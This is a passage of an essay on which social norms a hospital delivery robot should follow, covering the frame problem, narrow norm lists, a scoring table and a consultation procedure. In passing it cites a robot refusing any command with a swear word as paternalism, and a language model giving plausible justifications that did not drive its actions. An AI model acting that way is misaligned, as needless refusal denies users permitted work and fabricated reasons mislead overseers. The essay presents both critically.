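Garfinkel also found that people resist having to spell out what they mean. He had students press friends and relatives to explain ordinary remarks, and 23 students reported 25 such encounters. A woman who mentioned a flat tyre turned hostile when asked what she meant. A husband whose wife questioned him while they watched television told her to drop dead. A man who had said "How are you?" went red in the face when his acquaintance asked whether he meant health, money or schoolwork. These anecdotes come from the people who did the provoking, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone loses patience, but they do suggest that people demand that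 others leave some things unsaid. A robot trying to learn norms would violate this one if it asked a busy nurse to define "in a minute".

### Which facts matter

The fourth argument began as a technical puzzle about logic. Suppose a robot's program contains two statements: painting a box changes its colour, and moving a box changes its position. The robot paints a red box blue and moves it to the garden. Standard logic doesn't allow it to conclude that the box is still blue, because nothing in the program rules out that moving a box also changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a statement for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but with 40 actions and 500 properties, this would take nearly 20,000 statements. Researchers call this the *frame problem*, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, they have more or less solved it with forms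 of logic that assume things stay the same unless there is evidence that they have changed.

Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a harder question, which is how a robot could know which facts matter without first considering all of them. What matters depends on the context. But to recognise the context, the robot has to pick out its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some wider context. Hubert Dreyfus thought that this regress would defeat any attempt to write rules for relevance. Jerry Fodor added that nobody can say in advance that a given fact will never matter. For example, a sheet of paper taped to a door is usually irrelevant to a robot delivering linen, but it matters if it reads "Family only, please". If Dreyfus and Fodor are right, no list of relevant facts, or of rules for finding them, is complete.

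One reply is that people overlook relevant things too, as beginners at chess do. Fodor answered that this may excuse a robot for stopping its search early but does not establish where it should stop. Critics also point out that rule-based AI succeeded in narrow domains, such as chess, where the designers knew in advance everything that could matter. Someone designing a robot for a single ward can treat this criticism as advice to keep the domain narrow, although a ward is never as closed as a chessboard, since visitors and children come in and pipes burst.

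### The spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) combine several of these worries and apply them to robots in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (*AI Magazine*). They use *spirit* to mean the purpose and unstated limits that competent people read into a norm when circumstances are unusual. Drivers wait at a red light, but not forever at a broken one, and they go when a police officer waves them through. A shopper who brings twelve enormous crates to the "12 items or less" till obeys the sign but infuriates the people behind them. People tend to respond to this sort of obedience by rolling their eyes, which is a much fainter signal for a robot to learn from than a reprimand.

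The paper discusses three cases, beginning with a cleaning robot in a grocery store. If a fire alarm goes off, the robot's duty to clean conflicts with the need to keep the aisle clear. The robot also has to know where a norm stops applying, for instance beyond the tills, where people have already paid. The hardest part is accounting for the purposes norms serve, such as fairness, when other people are watching. If one customer is allowed to jump the queue for a good reason, others who see it may expect the same treatment.

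The crosswalk case comes from an incident in Pittsburgh. A delivery robot waiting for the light stopped on the kerb ramp and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road. The norm requires waiting for the signal, but part of its spirit is that nobody should wait in the only place where another person can pass.

When visitors and patients speak to the robot in the hospital hallway, it is polite for the robot to answer, but not to stop in the middle of a busy hallway to do so. A robot should also seem harmless to children, but that doesn't mean it should start a game with them while other people are trying to get to an appointment.

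A programmer could patch each of these, for example by adding "but not in the dip in the kerb" to the rule about traffic lights. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that adding qualifications will ever capture the spirit of a rule. They conclude that designers can neither ignore norms nor teach a robot every application of them.

The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute. People in a shared space will judge a robot by their norms whether or not its designers considered them. The argument for the second half rests partly on the endless variety of situations and partly on the limits of learning by watching, which cannot separate norms from other common behaviour. An action the robot never sees might be forbidden or just useless. The robot might also see someone break a norm and go unpunished. A robot that has never seen anyone push a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a truck will have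 no reason to do it when it is needed.

Their own proposal has the robot learn four things: what sort of situation it is in, which norms apply, which to follow when it cannot satisfy them all, and which permitted action best achieves its goal. In 2023 they considered only the last of these solved.

### Robots that learn without a list

All this is a strong objection to the team's list of a million norms, but a weaker one to a trained neural network, which has no list to complete. A network produces an answer for any scene, even one that nobody foresaw, and it may generalise from examples much as people do. Arnold and Scheutz doubted that training on human feedback could capture the spirit of "wait for your turn", and asked whether it would take 100 examples, 1,000 or more. Later language models have succeeded at predicting Americans' opinions, which suggests that the necessary number is attainable,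 at least for judging behaviour that somebody has already described in words.

This reply does not answer Hart's point about undecided aims. A network will classify the opening between two corridors as a doorway or not, even if the ward's staff have never considered the question. The network may be good at predicting what the staff would decide, but if they would disagree or need to talk it over, there is no decision yet to predict. A robot that acts on the network's output then in effect makes the decision for them.

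Garfinkel's argument still holds in part. Language models train on text that contains much of the background people share, but not what the staff on a particular ward know during a particular shift. Everyone at the nurses' station may know that the family in room 9 is saying goodbye to someone, though nobody has recorded it where a robot could find it.

The frame problem is different for networks. Its philosophical version concerned systems that reason over stored sentences. Some philosophers extend it to networks, but the regress of contexts does not prove that a network must fail. Networks do still miss what matters, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the queue in NormAct, but a designer can count such failures and reduce them.

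The only lesson that remains from Kripke's argument is that a network's usual behaviour cannot be the standard of what is correct, because a network, like a person, is disposed to make some errors. For a ward's norms, that standard has to come from the people on the ward.

A second reply is that people have no complete list either. A new hospital porter knows only some of the ward's customs when she starts. She soon does fine because she watches faces, asks when she is unsure, and apologises when she gets something wrong, and it would be odd to demand more of a robot.

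This is right but incomplete, because it takes for granted several of the porter's abilities. She notices when a situation is odd, whereas a robot that has registered two nurses only as two obstacles has no reason to ask anything. She also knows when a question would be unwelcome. Garfinkel's students were told to ignore this and ask deliberately pointless questions, though "May I go past?" would probably get a civil answer. An apology makes up for interrupting a chat, but not for delaying a patient on the way to surgery. And the porter's mistakes are limited to one person on one ward, while every robot running the same software may make the same mistake wherever it works.

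The arguments support only a fairly modest claim, that no set of rules or examples settles every case in advance, for robots or for people. This does not mean that robots must behave worse than people. But a designer who has finished the list still has to give the robot something safe to do in cases nobody prepared it for, and someone on the ward has to answer the robot's questions and change its norms afterwards.

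### Conforming and following

Some people would object that a machine never follows a norm, and that at best its movements match what the norm requires. Hart draws the same distinction between a chess player, who follows a rule when moving a piece, and a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square.

On Hart's account, they differ because the player would cite the rule if somebody challenged the move, would accept criticism for breaking it, and would criticise others who broke it. The player need not be thinking about the rule while making the move, just as drivers stop at red lights without thinking about rules. A robot could do some of what Hart describes. It could store the norm about doorways, cite it when a nurse asked why it had stopped where it did, and admit to having broken it.

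The explanation would have to be genuine, though. Hart warns that people sometimes make a decision on other grounds and pick a rule afterwards to justify it. A language model can just as easily write a plausible reason that had no influence on what the robot did. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* argues that only agents with explicit norms can justify their actions by pointing to those norms.

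Even a robot that passed Hart's test might not satisfy Malle and his co-authors, for whom compliance means doing something because others do it and demand it. Scheutz, one of those co-authors, says in Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* that engineers should speak of "norm alignment" instead of "value alignment", because machines have norms to meet but no values. He gives the example of holding an open umbrella over his head during a meeting, which would clearly break a norm but offend against nobody's values.

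The umbrella example shows that norms and values differ, but not that machines have no values. The article with Arnold gives that second claim a little more support. It notes that the "value" a reward-trained system calculates is only the reward it expects, which is not what people mean by their values. That is a good reason not to confuse the two, but it leaves open whether other machines might have values. Hospital ward staff can hold a delivery robot to a norm about doorways without answering that question.

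A nurse pushing a bed towards the linen robot needs it to pull in to the wall, whether it does so out of consideration or because of a line of code. The difference matters when circumstances change. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, complains that a digital assistant does not know "that, or why" it should not read out the weather report while its owner is asleep. A robot programmed only not to announce deliveries at night will wake a patient dozing at 3 p.m. after an operation. If it can also use the reason for the norm, it will stay quiet in the afternoon too, and will speak up at 3 a.m. when the corridor is filling with smoke.

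A robot's good manners can also mislead people. Arnold and Scheutz warn that when a robot acts in the spirit of a norm, people may credit it with understanding and sensitivity it lacks. For example, if a robot softly greets a crying visitor and then moves aside for her, she could reasonably assume that it has noticed she is upset and will tell a nurse.

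## Choosing a few norms for one place

No list of norms can be complete, so a designer has to choose where to stop. One option is to write only a few *narrow norms*, each for one kind of situation in one kind of place, such as "do not stop in a doorway of this ward". This leaves out most social norms, but a delivery robot never encounters most of the situations they apply to.

### Why a short list can be enough

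In the Robohub essay, Malle expects robots of the near future to have specific roles and work in limited contexts, which greatly reduces the number of norms each one has to learn. Given time, an elder care robot will know how to behave in a senior home. It may have little idea how to act in a kindergarten, but it never has to go to one. A human nurse needs to know the norms of many more places, since she may go from the ward to a parents' evening and then to a restaurant in one evening.

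A robot that works in one place needs far fewer norms than a person does, because few norms carry over from one scene to another. Suppose the linen robot meets five kinds of scene: the corridor by day, the corridor at night, the lift, the doorway of a patient's room and the linen store. At 20 norms per scene, it needs about 100, while a person familiar with 500 kinds of scene needs more than 9,500. Many of the 100 won't apply to a robot, since it doesn't wear a uniform or accept gifts from patients' relatives.

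With fewer scenes, the robot can also tell more easily which one it is in. Malle and colleagues explain that this is hard in general because scenes differ mainly in the relations between people and things, such as who is doing what and where, and almost any relation might matter. A corridor with 20 people and objects in total has 190 pairs, each of which could be related in many ways. In a limited domain, designers can give the robot a list of telltale signs and have it search only for those.

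Each sign can also help the robot find the next. If it sees a drugs trolley, it can guess that a medication round is under way and look for a nurse counting out tablets, whom nobody should interrupt. Finding the nurse makes the guess more likely to be right, and the robot can then apply the other norms of a medication round.

Limiting the robot to a few norms also makes planning easier. A robot that chooses among six actions at each of ten steps has about 60 million possible sequences, and comparing each of them with 9,500 norms would take more than 570 billion checks. Real planners discard most sequences early, but the number of possible checks helps explain why Malle and his co-authors want to limit the contexts. They also suggest letting prescriptions guide the planning, because any one context has only a manageable number of them. When a goal matches none of the robot's prescriptions,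 as when a visitor asks the linen robot to take flowers to room 9, the robot can say that this is not among its duties and ask before acting. It still has to check prohibitions, because it could deliver linen in a prohibited way, such as by driving between two nurses, but checking six norms takes little computation.

Finally, a team can test a short list of norms properly. It can stage two people talking in a corridor fifty times, sitting and standing, with and without a wheelchair, and count how often the robot goes round them. Nobody could do this for thousands of norms. In the podcast interview *Social robots with Bertram Malle* (Byford and Malle, 2019), Malle recommends adding new functions on top of ones that people have already tested. If something then goes wrong, the fault is probably in the new function. A team following this advice would get the linen robot to detect people reliably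 before trying to make it detect conversations.

Some people who would live with such robots also want them to have a narrow role. Participants in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence* (2026), a study of healthcare robots, thought that hospital robots should stay within clearly defined professional boundaries and justify their presence by being useful.

When Malle made this argument, somebody had to teach the robot each extra norm. Language models have since learned most common norms from text, so a short list no longer saves much teaching. It still saves work on testing and on recognition, which current models are weakest at.

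Models also seem able to follow a short list of norms. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, gives the model the rules of the house and a description of its rooms at the start. It reversed the relevant rules in 11 episodes to check whether models were following them or just general custom. Some models succeeded with both the original and the reversed rules. The test is small, but encouraging for a ward with unusual customs, such as one where staff want the robot to speak up as it comes round a blind corner.

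### Starting from principles, or from a general model

Scheutz describes a different order of work in the Tufts Now article. He would begin with the law and broad principles ("don't kill, don't steal, be polite"), then adapt these to the culture and the circumstances, and learn the local norms along the way. The principles apply everywhere, so the robot could still use them if a child ran up to it in the car park. A list of six corridor norms doesn't cover that situation.

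"Be polite" is as general as a value, and a robot that had only this principle would have to work out the details among real patients. A principle like "do not hit people" is more useful because it needs hardly any local interpretation. Designers should build in a few such principles, whatever else the robot learns. Scheutz has a patent on one way to enforce them, in which a copy of the robot's software runs through the intended behaviour in simulation. If the copy fails, the system overrides the robot or shuts it down.

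The two approaches overlap. Malle and his co-authors want a "hybrid" robot, which also starts with legal, moral and social norms suited to its role and then learns more. In the interview, Malle says it would be dangerous to put a powerful learning machine into a new setting as a blank slate. In practice, the approaches differ in how much the robot knows about local customs on its first day. With a narrow list, staff and designers agree on a few of the ward's customs beforehand, and the robot stays out of situations the list doesn't cover. The narrow list seems better for a hospital, since patients shouldn't have to put up with a robot's early mistakes.

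A third option is to write no norms at all and rely on a general model's common sense. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues for this using an old AI safety example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model already has this common sense, which researchers once thought would be hard to specify, so you can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. The instruction "Behave like a considerate porter" is shorter than any list of norms, and it also applies in places a list might leave out, such as the car park.

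An instruction to behave like a porter resembles the broad reminders tested in *NormAct*, which raised compliance only about half as much as stating the rule did. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap, but general knowledge about porters doesn't include the customs of a particular ward. *NormGym* compares a model in this position to a new member of staff on their first day at a care home.

Scheutz has another doubt about language models. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it credited him with a plausible book that doesn't exist. He told this story in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but testing is still a problem. A hospital can check whether a robot stops in doorways, but the instruction "behave like a porter" has no definite set of right answers to check against.

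A designer can combine the two, and *A theory of appropriateness* suggests how. It argues against one standard of conduct for every use of AI, because a standard meant to please everyone would please nobody. A comedy-writing app and a technical support app might run on the same model, but a joke that suits the first would be out of place in the second. So the model can be general even if the conduct is specialised. The linen robot could use a general model to interpret what its camera records, while its designers test and promise compliance with only six norms. The model's wider knowledge might help in cases nobody foresaw, but the hospital would not rely on it.

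### Norms instead of values

People who work on *AI alignment*, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, make a related argument on a larger scale. Values are hard to define, and people don't fully know their own. But people do learn the norms of their society, so learning norms is possible. Many norms only prohibit actions. A system that respects these still has many acceptable actions to choose from, and it could avoid the worst outcomes without working out what people ultimately want.

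Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the more usual target, which is to satisfy people's preferences. When several people are involved, the standard approach adds their preferences up:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

*U*₁(*x*) measures how much the first person likes outcome *x*, and *w*₁ is that person's weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this formula, provided that everybody's preferences are consistent enough to express as numbers and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. On the ward, somebody would have to measure a nurse's dislike of interruptions and a laundry manager's dislike of delays on the same scale, and then choose the weights. The nurse and the manager would agree much more easily that the robot should wait for up to a minute.

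Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want each AI system to follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated, or would agree to if they negotiated. Such a system has less to learn because it only has to follow a limited set of constraints. People are also more likely to agree on a few norms than on a single ranking of all possible outcomes.

The argument has limits. People can agree on a bad norm, as past societies did when they thought slavery appropriate. A very capable system might also find harmful actions that no norm forbids because nobody could do them before. Neither problem matters much for a linen trolley. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge a more relevant limit, which is that a model of what people want in one context probably won't work in another. Combining solutions to several narrow problems falls short of a general solution. A robot's perfect behaviour on one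 ward is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for a general-purpose assistant.

### Scoring the candidates

A robot will sometimes get a norm wrong, however carefully a team chooses its norms. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of any autonomous robot, and that developers should aim to make the remaining mistakes acceptable. It compares the task to building a playground, where the builders can't stop children from falling but can limit the height of the fall and put something soft underneath. A team choosing norms for a robot should likewise ask what will happen when the robot misapplies them.

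Five criteria seem to matter most in choosing the first few norms. Two of them concern a norm's benefit, which depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm a violation does. A designer can estimate both by following a porter around for a few days. A norm that matters once a month brings little benefit, and the team will get few chances to see whether it works.

The robot's sensors must also detect the situation in the ward's real lighting and with people walking in front of the camera. The people on the ward need to agree about what the norm requires, and they may agree less than a designer expects, even about important norms. When *Where Norms and References Collide* tested how people apply norms to particular scenes, participants largely agreed on what it means to cook with clean tools, but agreed much less about giving priority to cleaning up hazards, though presumably they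 all wanted hazards cleaned up. Since people can support a norm but disagree about how to apply it, the designer should show staff a sketch of the corridor, with the nurses and the robot marked, and ask what the robot should do.

The last criterion is a safe fallback, an action that will cause little harm when the robot is unsure. The robot needs somewhere to go rather than just stopping where it is, because stopping in a doorway would break the norm about doorways. The house descriptions in *LUDIUS* include a waiting point by each room's door, and a hospital could mark similar places on the robot's map, away from the doors themselves.

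The table scores six candidate norms from 1 to 3 on each criterion, where 3 is a reason to include the norm early. The scores are guesses for an imaginary ward.

| Candidate norm | Frequency | Harm if violated | Detection | Agreement | Fallback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not stop in a doorway or narrow the path | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Do not pass between people who are talking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
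| Pull in to the wall for a patient on a bed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Do not announce deliveries aloud at night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Greet people you pass | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Keep away from a distressed family | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

The pathway norm comes first because the robot meets doorways on every trip and a blocked one can delay a patient. Doorways also don't move, so the designers can put them on the map, and the robot can measure the remaining width with the same sensors it uses to avoid walls. Conversations are nearly as common but harder to detect, because two people standing close together may just be reading the same noticeboard. If the robot mistakes them for people talking, it takes a slightly longer route or waits for no reason, and neither does much harm.

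The order doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If harm counts double, the pathway norm still leads with 17, and the bed norm ties with the conversation norm at 15. Pulling in for a bed uses much of the same equipment as keeping a path clear, so a team could reasonably develop those two norms together. The announcement norm ties for third place, but it needs only a clock and a volume setting, so there is no reason to delay it.

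Adding up scores can give a trivial norm nearly as high a total as an important one. Greeting people gets 11 points, although it hardly matters and staff disagree about it. A sensible precaution is to leave out any norm that scores 1 for detection, agreement or fallback, whatever its total. That rules out greetings, but also the norm about distressed families, which is among the most important in the table. The robot can't be trusted to recognise grief, so the ward needs another way to protect the family, such as a button at the nurses' station that closes part of the corridor to the robot for an hour.

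### Where a narrow robot fails

One objection is that a robot like this will fail as soon as it leaves its setting. Malle largely accepts this in the interview with Byford, saying that nobody should take a robot into a new context without letting it learn about that context. A robot that works well for one family shouldn't suddenly start looking after the child or doing the shopping. He also mentions self-driving taxis. Drivers in Massachusetts are more aggressive than drivers in Rhode Island, so should a taxi change its habits at the state line? The same question arises for the linen robot at the double doors between the post-natal ward and oncology, but it is fairly easy to answer there because the robot has the doors' location and can switch to a different set of norms.

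Choosing norms for one place is harder when the setting can change while the robot stays where it is. A clinic corridor becomes a waiting room when appointments run late, and an escape route when there is a fire. So the designers need to limit the conditions in which the robot works, as well as the place. For example, they might allow it to work only when no alarm is sounding and fewer than ten people are in the corridor. Otherwise it should go to a waiting place, if the way is clear, and call someone.

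This works for changes the robot can detect, such as an alarm signal or a change in the number of people. But if a family outside room 9 has just had bad news and nobody has pressed the button, a robot with six norms will roll past with the linen as usual. A general model might detect that something was wrong, but it might also misread the scene and do something worse, which is a reason to have it alert a member of staff rather than improvise. Alerts also take up staff time, and if the robot needs help on every trip, staff might as well carry the linen themselves.

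A second objection is that norms built separately will interact, as the first two in the table already do. In a narrow corridor, a robot that waits for two nurses to finish talking may block the way for everyone else. It could pass a separate test of each norm and still fail when both apply.

Norms can still conflict when a robot works in one place, but a short list keeps the number of combinations small. Six norms make 15 pairs, or 57 combinations if groups of three or more are also counted. Twenty norms make 190 pairs, and 9,500 make about 45 million. A ward manager and a designer could talk through 15 pairs in an afternoon, then act out the awkward ones in the corridor.

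## Deciding whose norms to follow

When a ward manager and a designer go through those pairs of norms, there is no patient at the table. In the Robohub essay, Malle notes that people often ask whose norms a robot should learn. He thinks the answer is obvious: the norms of its community, as with a newborn child. A later paper builds the community into the definition. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as a list of five things:

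*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*, *P*⟩

The community, *S*, is a new item alongside the context, action, demand (*D*) and prevalence (*P*). *D* and *P* may differ between communities, even for the same action in the same corridor.

On a hospital ward, it is hard to say who belongs to the community *S*. Malle and colleagues compare finding out a community's norms to asking the locals in a foreign country, but the locals on a ward include a nurse who has worked there for ten years, a patient who arrived yesterday and a family who will leave at eight o'clock.

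Treating everybody as one community doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 40 members of staff rate "make a sound when approaching someone at night" at 0.1, which is close to forbidden, while two blind patients rate it at 0.9 because they otherwise can't tell that a robot is coming. The average is 0.14, so a robot that uses it will approach everyone silently at night, including the two blind patients.

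### How much norms differ between countries

People on a ward often come from many countries, so a designer might expect nationality to divide them most. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, measured how much norms differ between societies. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing and using a mobile phone, in ten situations, such as a library, a bus and a funeral. They also used dilemmas, such as whether it is worse to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin, to measure how each society weighs care and fairness towards individuals against loyalty, authority and purity.

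The differences were fairly small. People everywhere ranked the 150 combinations in a similar order, and norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Individualistic societies were more permissive overall. Ethiopia and Sweden were at opposite ends of the measure of individualism, and the estimated effect implies that average ratings would be roughly 0.9 points higher in Sweden than in Ethiopia on a six-point scale. But individualistic societies were relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, and were more permissive mainly about behaviour that people find vulgar.

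This helps with the linen robot, because blocking the way or talking over people is inconsiderate, not vulgar. When the researchers split the societies into a more and a less individualistic half, the two halves largely agreed on which behaviours were inconsiderate (a correlation of 0.92). A visiting family will probably find the same behaviours rude as the nurses do, though how much they mind may differ. However, the survey did not include a hospital or ask how close a stranger may come, and more than half the participants were students.

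Everyday norms also change slowly. The researchers compared their ratings for 22 societies with ratings from 2000 to 2003. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, by an average of 0.56 points, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most. Overall, though, people still frown on the same things they did twenty years ago.

A designer who can't survey every visitor's home country could use a language model to guess which behaviours are rude almost everywhere. Models are less reliable for comparing countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that newer models shrink the differences between countries by more than half, so a real gap of 0.9 points would come out as less than 0.45. Nor would a model be useful for deciding how a particular family wants a robot to behave, because even a perfect national average would be a poor guide to one family.

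A robot can't safely guess a visitor's culture. Lena Fiedler's blog post on robots in public spaces, *What's appropriate?!*, gives the example of a robot that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. Fiedler also objects to giving every robot one fixed set of manners, because the set will reflect whichever group chose it. Asking people which language they want avoids both problems, but this only works for things each person can choose separately, unlike the noise level in a corridor, which everyone there shares.

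### Seven troubles with following norms

A norm may be bad even when nearly everybody shares it. In 2023, the philosophers Coggins and Steinert used this point to criticise the idea that robots will behave well if they follow norms, and described seven troubles with it.

The first is *norm bias*. People who choose norms for a robot tend to choose their own group's, often without noticing. A receptionist robot in western Europe might offend Muslim women who wear a veil by politely asking visitors to uncover their faces, which its designers regard as good manners at work.

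The designers might also choose norms for other people's good, which is *paternalism*. A robot that refuses any command containing a swear word makes its users follow a standard they never agreed to. A medical robot could go further and tell patients to lose weight when they haven't asked for advice.

Letting users vote avoids this but can produce a *tyranny of the majority*. If 51% of users want the robot to follow a norm and 49% don't, nearly half will think it behaves badly. Even a larger majority can support a bad norm, as most white Americans did when they supported racial segregation.

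A vote can also misrepresent what people want. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people follow a norm they privately dislike because each thinks the others approve, as the nurses do when they wait for a senior doctor to finish chatting. A robot that learns this norm from a survey or by watching people will follow it too, which will make the norm look more popular than it is.

Sometimes people know that a norm is unfair and follow it anyway out of habit. Coggins and Steinert call this a *path of least resistance*. Staff who believe in equality might still recommend a masculine voice for a robot that gives orders and a feminine one for a robot that looks after people. If the designers give the first robot a feminine voice instead, some staff may resent taking orders from it.

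Norms also become outdated. When Covid arrived, people in Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a robot that still offered its hand would have been a nuisance. But updating a robot's norms automatically is risky. A person who breaks a norm may be starting a change or just being rude, so the robot could drop a norm that everybody else still wants.

Finally, robots can change norms. Patients with a nurse-like robot would have to remember that it can't raise their dose of painkillers, and nurses would have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for too long. The new habits might be worse than the old ones. Some researchers have found that people who regularly use voice assistants begin to sound abrupt with other people.

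### Keeping right and keeping quiet

Most of these examples involve robots that talk, give orders or provide care. A linen trolley that only keeps right in the corridor and stays quiet at night does much less, so some of these problems may not apply to it.

Keeping right is a good norm for the robot to follow. Everybody gains from having an agreed side, so few people secretly dislike it and no majority is imposing its tastes. Visitors from countries where people keep left may hesitate at first. The norm can become outdated overnight if the hospital introduces a one-way system, but whoever announces the change can also tell the robot's operator. A subtler risk is that people will start leaving the right-hand side free for the robot and lose half their corridor.

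Keeping quiet is harder because silence has drawbacks, and the case of the two blind patients shows how a majority can get its way to the detriment of others. Bias also matters, especially if the robot does more than keep quiet itself. If it asks a family who are praying or mourning aloud to lower their voices, it is enforcing the staff's norm on them. The designers can avoid most of the paternalism by having the robot apply norms only to its own behaviour and leave staff to speak to visitors.

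### Can a robot do without norms?

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) reply briefly to the critics that once a robot enters a shared space, norms are at work whether or not its designers have considered them. They add that people need norms to bring about change, and that someone with bad intentions can exploit a robot without norms as easily as one with them. They concede that the critique deserves a fuller answer.

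The main point seems right, since a robot without norms would treat people in whatever way gave it the shortest route. The point about change is also plausible. Nurses who want to end the custom of waiting for the doctor need some accepted way to raise the matter, such as a staff meeting where juniors may speak.

But the reply answers a stronger claim than the one Coggins and Steinert made. They said that researchers should continue to build norm-compliant robots, and objected to assuming that the norms are good. Even if people will judge a robot by a norm, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to obey it. Staff might think a robot rude for making a consultant wait while a cleaner passes, but it may be right to let the robot do so anyway.

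Designers can also avoid some norms. A delivery robot that signals with lights and a chime needs no voice, so nobody has to decide whether it should sound like a man or a woman.

Fiedler goes further and encourages engineers to build robots that defy social norms, including "counter-stereotypical" and "surprising" robots. That might work for a museum guide robot, but people in a hospital corridor need to predict where a robot trolley will go. Any defiance there should be limited to norms that treat some people worse than others.

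### Whether robots need human manners

Human norms may also be the wrong standard for a machine that differs from a person in size, shape and sound. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, doubted that designers could simply give robots the norms humans follow when approaching people. In one study, people were more lenient towards a robot that invaded their personal space than towards a person who did. In another, the researchers varied the sound, size and speed of an approaching robot. They concluded that a robot can annoy people less by using features of its own to signal what it is about to do.

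An earlier experiment complicates this result. In *Don't stand so close to me*, a person or a robot approached each participant, slowly or quickly. To the researchers' surprise, participants did more to compensate for the intrusion, for example by moving away, when the robot approached than when the person did.

The two results may be compatible, because people can excuse a machine and still get out of its way. You might not blame a trolley for coming too close, since it doesn't know any better, but still step back further because you don't trust it to stop. On a ward, the stepping back matters more than the blame, because a nurse who has to flatten herself against the wall ten times a shift is worse off even if she never complains. So people will probably forgive some occasional mistakes, but their leniency is a poor reason to relax the norms.

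In some respects, a robot should probably meet a higher standard than a porter. When a porter and a nurse meet in a doorway, either might reasonably go first, because both have work to do. A robot can nearly always give way, because a ten-second delay affects nobody unless its load is urgent. A robot also needs some norms of its own. A porter who hummed all the way down the corridor would seem odd, but a low hum might be the most considerate way for a robot to alert somebody who can't see it.

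### How a robot's wording can weaken people's norms

Robots that talk can also affect what people think is acceptable, sometimes by accident. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argue that robots that use language are especially likely to influence human morality because people naturally see them as moral agents.

A robot can accidentally imply that a forbidden action is acceptable when it responds to an ambiguous request. Suppose the linen robot also carries patients' charts, and a visitor asks it to show him "her chart". There are two charts on board, so the robot asks which of the two women he means. Its question implies that it may show a chart to a visitor, even though it would never have shown him either one. This happens because many robots ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before their software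 checks whether the request violates a norm.

Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, reports two experiments on such questions, one using text and the other using videos of a person and a robot. In the video experiment, participants answered the same questions before and after watching, and the researchers compared those who saw the robot ask about an objectionable command with a control group. On two of the questions, the groups probably differed by about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations, a substantial but imprecise effect. Those who saw the robot ask about the command had become less inclined to apply the norm to the situation in the video. However, participants only answered questions about a video, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would behave differently at work a week later.

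In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) address this problem by having the robot list every possible meaning of the request and check each one against its norms before it replies. In the example, the robot would find both meanings forbidden and refuse instead of asking which chart the visitor wants. Jackson also found evidence that the wording of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, so a visitor who didn't know the rule about charts should get a mild answer.

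It may be easier for a robot to weaken a norm than to strengthen one. In a die-rolling game where people could cheat, moral advice from a small humanoid robot didn't reduce cheating, although one version of the advice did when a person gave it. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect robots to improve people's behavior, but it should make sure they don't imply permission for things the ward forbids.

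### A procedure for the ward

Malle and Rosen's team recommend starting with the robot's community and role, then interviewing the people concerned and reading the hospital's manuals and nursing training materials. They call the result a *starting norm base* because they expect people to correct it. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't settle what to do when those people disagree. The following steps are one way to handle disagreement, and a small hospital could complete them in a few weeks.

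1. **List people by how the robot affects them.** Cleaners and night staff meet it more often than consultants do. The list should include people whom an ordinary norm may fail, such as patients who are blind, deaf or confused, wheelchair users, and families who don't speak the local language. Patients leave after a few days, so the team should also ask patient groups, interpreters and the chaplaincy.

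2. **Ask them separately and in private.** A junior nurse may not contradict a doctor in a meeting. Each person should say what they want and also what they think others expect, because a gap between the two answers across a whole group is a sign of pluralistic ignorance. The team should keep each group's answers apart instead of averaging them.

3. **Find out who pays for each norm.** A majority can choose which side of the corridor the robot uses, since either side will do. If a norm puts a real burden on a few people, the team should adopt it only with their agreement or after finding a way to remove the burden.

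4. **Let anybody object.** The robot should carry the name and phone number of somebody at the hospital who can change its behaviour. The supplier shouldn't have the final word. One well-founded objection from a patient should be enough to start a review, and the robot can use its safe fallback in the meantime.

5. **Write down the decision and the reason for it.** A new ward manager can then tell whether the reason still holds. The team should set a date for the next review, perhaps in six months, and bring it forward after a change such as an outbreak of infection. At each review, somebody should also check what people have started doing differently because of the robot.

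The third step gives some people more influence than their numbers would, but this doesn't have to end in a veto of every norm. The team can often change the robot so that nobody has to give way. If that fails, the team can offer an exception to anybody who asks, so the robot doesn't have to guess from appearances who needs one. It can also remove the feature that causes the trouble, as with the voice.

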